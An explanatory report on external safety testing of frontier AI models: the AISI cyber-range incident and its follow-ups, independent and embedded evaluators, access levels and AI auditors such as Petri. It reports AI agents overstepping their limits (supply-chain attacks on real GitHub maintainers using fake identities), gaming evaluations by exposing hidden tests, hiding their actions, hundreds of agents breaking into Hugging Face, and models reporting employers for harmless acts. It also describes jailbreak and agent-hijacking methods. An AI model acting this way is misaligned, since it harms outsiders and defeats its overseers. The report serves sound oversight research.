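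What the government testers tell the public depends partly on the developers, who own the models and much of the information about them. Testers who need developers to invite them back also have a reason to be tactful, as OpenAI's outside experts do. AISI has still published some very unflattering results, including those described below.

The agencies don't need permission to test a model that anyone can download. In 2026 AISI found that two such models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI and CAISI also jointly tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 and found that it trailed the leading closed American models.

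### From a finding to a fix

In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security holes in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a web browser on a customer's behalf. OpenAI's engineers first thought that other protections made the holes harmless. CAISI then combined the two holes with an attack that hijacked the agent, and got past the protections about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the customer on any website they were logged in to. OpenAI fixed both holes within one business day.

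Progress against jailbreaks is harder to measure than progress in fixing holes in ordinary software. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a British government announcement from December 2025, says that the institute's red teamers found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested. But it also says that the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak rose roughly 40-fold between one generation of models and the next, from minutes to several hours.

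That figure depends on the attackers' methods as well as on the defences. Two months later, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so several hours of an expert's time may no longer be the right estimate of the effort an attack takes.

### The test of July 2026

In July 2026 AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. In 122 runs with seven models, AI agents had to find a protected piece of data inside the network, a challenge called capture the flag. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that staff had given the agents access to the open internet because a human attacker would have it. Staff had also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, to see the most the models could do.

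In ten of the runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations that had nothing to do with the challenge. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one run.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which hides malicious code in a component that other software relies on. It submitted the code to a real open-source project on GitHub. It then looked up the project's maintainers, the people who decide which changes to accept, and invented several identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone challenged the change in public, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A maintainer refused the code.

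Another agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found the messages and used the accounts it had left behind.

This went on from 25 to 28 July. AISI found out when its general security monitoring detected traffic through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour, but AISI had not been monitoring the test itself. It found no evidence of real harm, but admits that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people being alert, with no technical barrier as a backup.

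AISI's mistakes contributed to the agents' overstepping. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the challenge appear unsolvable without going beyond the task. AISI also had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it did not think models with modern safety training needed that instruction. But agents also overstepped in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

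On 21 July AISI had already reported models cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. In one test that staff had accidentally made impossible to complete, AISI caught a model running code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems.

### Did Mythos 5 think the people were real?

During the attack, Mythos 5 called the maintainers "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. AISI's follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), investigated whether this was an honest mistake.

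The researchers started from the moment just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far, and they edited that summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue while another AI system imitated the internet, so that nothing reached anyone outside. Separately, they asked Mythos 5 direct questions about the maintainer.

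After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task, but after 16 edits it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section saying "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Mythos 5 gave poor arguments that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, but a human programmer who uses AI tools would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument and found that Mythos 5 used them more than any other model they tested. All the invalid arguments they observed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and that conclusion allowed the attack to continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training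 had favoured finishing tasks, but they did not have enough information about Anthropic's training to confirm this.

Other models besides Mythos 5 also acted against their stated judgement. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The result depends somewhat on the question asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, only three models, all Anthropic's, showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

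Anthropic published its own investigation, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on the same day, 23 October. In it, the company accepts that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine runs and affected real people. Arghire (2026) reports in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that Anthropic judged the behaviour severe for both overreach and dishonesty.

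Both investigators had a stake in the findings, since AISI had left the internet connection open and Anthropic had trained the model. Their broad agreement still gives the findings some credibility, because each had a reason to put more of the blame on the other. AISI is also sharing the transcripts with METR, an independent evaluator, for a separate review.

### Eight models, 100 scenarios

AISI tested eight models on 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges to find out how common the behaviour was. Each challenge began with a summary of failed attempts, and the researchers recorded how often the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. They also read the models' written reasoning to see why the models sometimes held back.

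| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back in other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
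| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last two models have the same score for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it met or expected difficulties, such as in setting up an account, so it might well attack where doing so was easier. Greater capability could therefore explain part of the rise from GPT-5.5 to Astra, as Järviniemi and colleagues suggest, because such difficulties may not stop a more capable model.

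AISI published its findings on Astra on 28 September, the day before OpenAI launched its Astra-based dots. The findings did not necessarily justify delaying the launch, because in 89% of runs Astra stated in its reasoning that its tools' replies were fabricated. Astra may behave differently when it believes the replies are genuine, but its attacks were outside its instructions either way.

### How AISI changed its tests

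AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident and resumed most testing around 1 October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped with the changes.

Agents used to have internet access as standard in these tests. AISI staff now have to justify giving an agent access, and they control which parts of the network it can reach. Live monitoring of each run can flag or block actions outside the task. AISI also designs its tests assuming that a capable model may overstep, and checks that the intended solution works.

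These changes are sensible, and most would have made sense before July. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in its other evaluations. It had made an exception for the cyber ranges when models were weaker, and concedes that it was too slow to reconsider that exception as they improved.

### What a clean result is worth

Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5 in the 100 scenarios. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. The reason may be better training or evaluation awareness, a model's recognition, voiced or not, that it is probably being tested. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave worse when it doesn't suspect one.

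Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot separate the two explanations. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model acts as its developers intend, in only 2% of runs. The newer Anthropic models raised it much more often. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

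Suppose a tester runs such a model 100 times and sees no attack. If every run counts equally, the tester can be 95% confident that the model attacks less than about 3% of the time. But if the model suspected a test in 96 of those runs, only the other four directly show what it does when it suspects nothing. With four clean runs, the tester can be 95% confident only that the attack rate is below about 53%.

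The 96 runs still show that the model can identify what its developers want and will do it when it infers that someone may be checking, which is a better result than Mythos 5's. They don't show what it does otherwise, and a customer needs to know that before leaving an agent alone with a company's email.

Counting the runs in which a model voices suspicion may not be enough to measure its awareness of being tested either. When researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the test was for, it recognised an alignment evaluation 45% of the time, but it had raised the idea unprompted in 2% of runs. The question may have suggested the answer, so the true level of awareness during the task could be between those figures or outside them.

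A model's belief that its targets are simulated undermines a bad result less than a good one, though it might make the model attack more freely, and the test would then exaggerate the danger. In July, Mythos 5 called its targets simulated while attacking real people, and some models say they are in a simulation even in ordinary use. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says that none of it is real.

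AISI is trying to make its simulations more convincing, but this has become difficult. For example, the researchers left Astra out of their replays of the July incident because it was too aware of the simulation for them to trust the results. The original test was convincing because it involved the real GitHub and real maintainers, which AISI can't safely use again.

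## Independent evaluators: from days before launch to access inside the company

Private organisations also test models before release. An independent evaluator is an outside body that assesses a model, by red teaming or other tests, and reaches its own conclusions. Until 2026, developers usually gave these evaluators a nearly finished model for a few days or weeks before launch. Some evaluators now work inside the companies, where they can examine training, internal tests and the software that monitors AI agents.

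### METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit that studies whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. It began as part of the Alignment Research Center, another nonprofit, and separated in December 2023. At first it mostly measured what agents can do, from making small edits to a program to doing AI research without human help. More recently it has also studied whether agents might do things nobody intended, and whether anyone could detect and stop them.

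Apollo Research specialises in testing for deception, in which a model covertly pursues a goal its developer does not share, for example by disabling oversight or deliberately doing badly in a test. Apollo Research states in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) that it has worked with all the leading developers on tests before release. SecureBio covers biological risks, and its tests of GPT-6.2 Astra revealed a weakness that the filters had hidden.

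METR depends on donations from foundations and individuals, plus some public money. AISI has contributed, and the European Union's AI Office pays METR for technical advice. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. In the six months to August 2026, it raised about $71 million in commitments, according to METR's *Updates*.

The companies do give METR a lot of free use of their models, for research and engineering as well as evaluations. A developer that fell out with METR could therefore stop it from testing the next model before release, but could not bankrupt it.

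### What METR could publish about GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, before its release. OpenAI supplied the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version and access to the model's written reasoning. It also answered a questionnaire about risks inside the company.

METR tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do software tasks that the model completes half the time. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to mark it.

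The estimated time horizon therefore depended on how METR treated the attempts that involved cheating. If METR counted them as failures, the estimate was about 11 hours. If METR discarded them, it was 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. If METR counted them as successes, it exceeded 270 hours, which is beyond the range METR's tasks can measure reliably.

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based partly on the long-term trend and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. An evaluator with a few weeks and an inconclusive test may have to rely on the company it is evaluating for evidence.

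OpenAI also had some control over what METR could say. METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. The two had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR says the review did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

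### How long evaluators get

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, says that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most serious risks and testing methods. Evaluators have usually had much less. The table draws on *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen's collection of figures from system cards and METR's reports. An AI model compiled the collection, and miclchen spot-checked it.

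| Model | Evaluator | Time for access or testing |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (September 2024) | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days, with an earlier checkpoint |
| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | METR | 15 days, or about three weeks by METR's own account |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | Apollo Research and AISI | Under a week |
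| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | CAISI | One week, with at least two or three days of red teaming |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | CAISI | One week |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |

METR came closest to the Code's figure with GPT-5. It received a first checkpoint on 10 July, four weeks before the release on 7 August. But it gave OpenAI preliminary results on 1 August and describes three weeks of work. AISI had three working days with Opus 4.6, less than a sixth of the time the Code recommends.

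These figures may not be typical, because developers often do not publish how long outsiders had access. The o1, GPT-4.5 and o3 tests also took place before the Code existed. Evaluators may need part of their access period to set up their software, which leaves less time for testing.

Anthropic gave Apollo Research one checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, then released the model on 5 February. Apollo has indicated that it had less time to test than those dates suggest. According to the system card, as miclchen quotes it, Apollo decided not to provide a formal assessment because it expected the experiments it needed to take "a significant amount of time" to develop.

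The missing experiments probably concerned evaluation awareness, since Apollo Research lists Opus 4.6 among the models whose written reasoning included speculation about whether they were being tested. A formal conclusion after a few days might therefore have given readers false confidence.

A model tested early may change before release. That gives developers some reason to keep the testing window short, but it is a better reason to let evaluators start early and retest later versions than to limit them to three days.

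### Three levels of access

More time is of limited use if evaluators can see only the model's answers. In January 2026, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, proposed three levels of access, each including everything in the level before it:

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Time | When it might be suitable |
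|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, black-box | Answers and written reasoning, earlier checkpoints, a version without safety training, and the option to switch filters off | The model's standing instructions, topics in its training data, its safeguards and how well they perform | At least 20 business days | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| 2, grey-box | The probability of each possible next word, the filters' verdicts, and further training on the evaluator's own data | Detailed methods of internal tests, and the settings and tools the product uses | At least 20 business days | A large jump in ability |
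| 3, white-box | All the model's internal calculations, any form of further training, and the filters themselves | Full internal test reports, a detailed breakdown of the training data, and rules on which employees can use the model | More than 20 business days | A release decision that depends on the results |

Charnock and colleagues think these levels match three standards the EU Code mentions: best practice, the state of the art and "more innovative" methods. They acknowledge that the Code can be read in other ways. By their criteria, most of the access windows above were too short even for level 1.

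Deeper access can reveal rare behaviour much faster. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of answering "yes" to a dangerous request. A tester who sees only its answers needs about 3,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing at least one "yes". A tester with grey-box access can read that probability after a single request.

Grey-box access also lets evaluators train the model further, which can bring out dangerous abilities that its safety training had hidden. White-box access lets them check the model's internal calculations for signs that it is lying, deliberately underperforming or hiding a backdoor (a harmful behaviour that only a particular input triggers). Charnock and colleagues say such flaws can be very hard to find from the model's answers alone, even if the developer explains in detail how it built the model. Most of the evidence for white-box testing comes from open models,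 though, and as of January 2026 Charnock and colleagues had found no case of outside evaluators trying it on a closed one.

An experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI shows why the extra access matters. Apollo edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 and let the model continue. When Apollo removed remarks about being tested, the share of runs with covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate comparison, the share fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when Apollo inserted such remarks. Testers with standard black-box access cannot edit a model's reasoning.

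Reading the reasoning isn't always enough either. Apollo cites Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, in which the model mentioned in 0.8% of cases that it was being tested, while tools that examined its internal calculations found unspoken signs that it was aware of this in 6.5%. Apollo would benefit from deeper access, but Anthropic's figures support its argument for it.

### What access costs a developer

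Charnock and colleagues discuss the security risks to developers and the demands on their staff's time. An evaluator that can see the probability of each word may be able to work out details of the model's size and design. Records of successful attacks on the filters could leak, and a dishonest evaluator could use a version without safeguards to plan a cyberattack. Evaluators who work with several developers might also unintentionally carry one company's methods to another.

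METR reported in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key to public models and that attackers had later probed its public systems. METR believes no sensitive information was reached. The incidents still show a security risk, since a similar theft could be much more serious if the key gave access to an unreleased model without safeguards.

Developers also need staff to negotiate the terms, set up secure access and answer questions, often just before a launch. Longer tests can occupy those staff for weeks and may delay the release.

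Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage these problems. They suggest keeping the model on the developer's own servers, giving evaluators temporary accounts, recording everything they open and appointing one employee to coordinate the work. They argue that developers could offer level 2 now. Many of these precautions come from other industries, and their success there does not prove that they would protect an AI model. However, some developers had already given outsiders parts of level 2.

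### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation. METR investigated and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be finding out how OpenAI scored the evaluation rather than stealing the answers.

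Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (29 September 2026) argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught this incident because it arose much earlier in development. It also gives three broader reasons why such tests fall short. Some of the worst harm may happen while a developer uses a model internally, long before release. The danger depends partly on how the company monitors the model and responds to warnings, which a test of the model alone cannot assess. Evaluation awareness, where a model recognises that it is being tested, can distort the results.

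Apollo is right about the timing, since an evaluator who received the finished model shortly before launch could not have prevented an attack that had already happened. But tests before release can reveal the tendency behind such an attack. METR's June report on GPT-5.6 Sol had already described an OpenAI model breaking rules to uncover hidden tests and answers. The report did not predict an attack by hundreds of agents, but it was a relevant warning.

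An evaluator inside the company might not have caught the break-in either. AISI designed and ran its own cyber test in July, yet its agents acted against outsiders for three days before staff noticed. An embedded evaluator would have needed to be watching the right test, with tools that could detect communication between agents, and to have someone with the authority to stop it.

### Steps towards working inside

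Evaluators had started to look inside the companies before the attack. When METR reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage risk in October 2025, it received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed important employees.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR assessed the risk of rogue deployments, in which AI agents run inside a company without its control. METR said it had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report.

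METR also red-teamed the systems that two developers use to monitor their internal agents for misbehaviour. One of its employees spent three weeks on Anthropic's system and found several new weaknesses, which METR reported in March 2026. In October it reported on a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, in which a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, also found new weaknesses. Somebody testing a chatbot through its public website could not have done either exercise.

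### Six evaluators at Anthropic

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training as well as finished models. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge on 12 September. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence made a much looser pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

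Anthropic began to carry out its commitment on 15 October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety, because some of that information would help criminals or competitors. The company therefore wants evaluators to see what it can't publish and to publish their conclusions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

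Anthropic provides METR's six-person team with workspace and computers. The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) describes the team's access to internal tools as nearly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), but it can require the team to redact certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

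METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks later, illustrates how much that power matters. It examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

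METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and to say whether the redactions affected important findings. It published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. This is much better than silent editing, because readers know what kind of evidence is missing. They still cannot check METR's reasoning, and METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

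### Four organisations at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its arrangement on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit laboratory that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire develops tools for examining what happens inside them.

The terms are known in most detail for Apollo and Transluce, and they differ from METR's terms at Anthropic:

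| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Broad risk assessments | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether anyone would detect it | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating |
| Duration | Ongoing, under Amodei's commitment | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Control over publication | Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto conclusions | OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results on models used only inside the company |

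Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will study training, evaluations and internal use. They will ask whether training rewards models for undermining human control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened inside OpenAI, and whether the company could detect the reasoning behind it.

METR's work at OpenAI covers one very large training run, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR can test checkpoints from the run, read records of what the model did during training, and decide what to investigate first. OpenAI has also provisionally agreed to another assessment of its monitoring. Goodfire will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training, mainly to benefit OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's arrangement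 looks much like contract work.

Money is less of a concern with METR, which accepts none from AI companies, or with Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that neither Transluce nor its staff will take payment for the pilot, although OpenAI will provide computing, equipment and workspace. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends and can screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest.

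Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted report, so it could learn of a serious problem with an internal model that Transluce cannot mention publicly.

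### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

OpenAI claims that the agreements satisfy the White House accord. Mowshowitz finds this plausible, since the accord asked companies to work with independent evaluators and OpenAI is doing so. Altman's own pledge was more demanding. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that he had promised evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems.

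Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators have very narrow access and that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where they might learn about problems that nobody thought to show them. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

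Apollo also cannot publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This rule could prevent mistakes and protect confidential information, but it gives OpenAI time to manage an embarrassing disclosure. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said evaluators can ask to speak to more employees and have a process for getting statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, the ones most important for assessing key safety claims.

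OpenAI's programme is a useful start, though the company has not yet kept Altman's promise. Evaluators get much more than a few days with a finished model. METR's access to a major training run could reveal how a fault developed, which a test just before launch could not. But an employee can usually talk to colleagues without prior approval and follow a problem beyond a fixed list of topics. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to employee-level access.

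Anthropic came closer to keeping its promise on access, but its redactions show that wide access does not guarantee that the public will learn what evaluators see. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

### Can METR hold Anthropic to account?

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, who sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), published before METR's team started work, rejects the comparison. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and its office is in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit.

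Gyges also considers METR too small for the task and points out that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The comparison with banks fails on this second point, because banking supervisors have legal powers and a bank cannot dismiss them. METR can tell the public that Anthropic has refused it access, but it cannot force Anthropic to grant it.

METR disclosed its social ties to Anthropic, and they do not prove that its conclusions are biased. In its report on Anthropic's research, METR raised public concern about how much AI was accelerating the company's work and said that Anthropic had withheld most of the best evidence. This suggests that METR can criticise a company it knows well. But it doesn't give METR power over Anthropic's decisions, and a team of six can examine only part of what the company does.

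Apollo Research makes a more limited case for outside evaluators. Developers know their own training far better than outsiders can, but detecting deception takes specialised skills that do little to improve a product. An outside organisation can build those skills by working with several developers. It can also review material that a company won't publish and report only the conclusion. Apollo says this works only if such reviews become standard across the industry, because one cooperative developer would not provide enough work or comparisons.

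### Do companies act on the findings?

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center published on 18 November 2026, looked for public evidence that companies change anything after an outside evaluation. The researchers collected 449 reports from governments, universities and evaluation organisations, published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about leading models.

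The researchers classified 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible danger by the developers' own safety standards. They judged 179 significant enough to assess for a company response. For 154 of those 179 (86%), they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented. A response counted only if the company described a particular remedy, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and explicitly linked it to the evaluation.

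Companies may still have acted on some of that 86% of findings, since a developer might fix a problem quietly or announce a new safeguard without crediting the evaluator who prompted it. The researchers were looking for responses like OpenAI's repair of the ChatGPT Agent holes that CAISI found, which OpenAI described publicly, naming the agency. OpenAI's updated version of GPT-6.2 Astra came after the period they studied, but a similar repair during that period would not have counted if only SecureBio had described it.

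The other 25 findings, about 14%, are therefore a minimum for how often companies responded, and the true figure could be much higher. The low number still matters because customers and governments cannot give companies credit for repairs they cannot see. It also leaves evaluators unsure whether to retest a weakness or whether the company has decided to accept it.

The researchers also documented an influence on government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action. They recommend formal rules for access, company responses, repairs and follow-up checks, based on the oversight of industries such as food, drugs, transport and finance. Requiring developers to reply publicly to each serious finding, even if only to explain why they disagree, would make the next such study far easier to interpret.

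## AI auditors, and the exchange between Anthropic and OpenAI

People can read only a small part of what a model writes, so developers and evaluators now use AI models for much of the testing. An attacker or auditor model sends messages to the model being tested (the target), and a judge model scores the conversation. People then read the worst-scoring transcripts and check whether the scores are right. It is practical to repeat this process thousands of times, but what people see depends on which messages the auditor wrote and which flaws the judge detected.

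### Half a million questions

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, used this method on a chatbot built from Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. They were looking for questions that got offensive answers. Gopher itself wrote the questions, the chatbot answered them, and a smaller model estimated the probability *r* that each answer was offensive. They tried four ways of generating questions:

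| Method | How the attacker produces questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | It continues a list headed "List of questions to ask someone" | 3.7% of 500,000 questions got an offensive answer |
| Few-shot | The list already contains five questions, usually ones that worked before | More offensive answers, with about the same variety |
| Supervised learning | Researchers train it further on questions that worked | About as many offensive answers as few-shot, with less variety |
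| Reinforcement learning | Researchers reward it according to how offensive the answers are | Over 40% offensive answers at the most aggressive setting, but most questions followed one pattern |

The few-shot method picked each example question with probability proportional to *e*^(*r*/0.1), where *r* was the score of its answer, so it was about 3,000 times as likely to pick a question whose answer had scored 0.9 as one whose answer had scored 0.1. For reinforcement learning, the reward was −ln(1 − *r*), which is about 0.7 when *r* is 0.5 and 4.6 when *r* is 0.99.

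An attacker that earns rewards this way tends to find one question that works and repeat it. To discourage this, Perez and colleagues added a penalty for drifting too far from the attacker's original way of writing. When they weakened the penalty, the success rate passed 40%, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?" Blocking that word would have removed most of the failures on the list but left the chatbot nearly as offensive as before.

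None of the methods had both the highest success rate, which is useful for imitating a determined attacker, and the most variety, which is useful for finding different faults. Other prompts from the attacker led the chatbot to give out real hospital phone numbers as its own and to repeat private text from its training data. In longer conversations, one offensive reply tended to lead to more.

### How Petri runs an audit

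Gopher's questions were mostly single attempts to start a conversation. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, has an auditor that can invent an entire situation and keep it going for many turns. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the documentation for the tool's third version, describes an audit that works roughly like this:

1. A researcher picks or writes a seed instruction, a short description of what to investigate. One of the built-in seeds tests whether the target flatters a user who is having a manic episode.
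2. The auditor invents the user and writes the target's standing instructions. If the target needs tools, such as a file system, the auditor makes those up too and writes their replies.
3. The auditor talks to the target for up to 30 turns by default. If the target resists, the auditor can go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else.
4. The judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on as many as 38 dimensions, including unprompted flattery, dangerous behaviour, admirable behaviour and awareness of being tested. It explains each score and cites the messages that support it.
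5. Researchers read the most worrying transcripts and rewrite the seed if the auditor misunderstood it.

A full run uses more than 170 seeds and typically takes a few hours. To test manually, researchers would have to build each simulated workplace, fill it with emails and documents, and read every transcript.

In Petri's first trial, Anthropic ran 111 seeds on 14 models and noticed that some models tried to report their fictional employers for wrongdoing. It then varied the scenario one factor at a time. Models reported less when their instructions gave them less freedom to act, when the company's leaders were not involved, and when the wrongdoing was less serious. But some still tried to report a company for harmless acts, such as putting sugar in sweets or pouring clean water into the sea. Anthropic suspects that the models were partly following familiar stories about whistleblowers. Petri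 built each new version of the company, so researchers could test that idea quickly.

### What Petri's scores compare

Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked best in the first trial, with slightly less misaligned behaviour than GPT-5. Anthropic made both the test and Sonnet 4.5. It acknowledged that the model often speculated about whether it was being tested, which made the comparison harder to interpret.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seeds, for a total of 181, and used models from different companies as auditors and judges to reduce the influence of any one of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 each audited every target on every seed, producing 362 transcripts per target. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 judged every transcript. Among the targets, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best, and both rarely helped with misuse or deceived users. Grok 4 more often took actions nobody had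 requested and misrepresented them when questioned.

Opus 4.5 was therefore one of three judges of its own behaviour, though the other two came from rival companies. The scores are also mainly useful for comparing models, because a model's absolute score depends on how many seeds could provoke bad behaviour, and Anthropic says that number is largely arbitrary.

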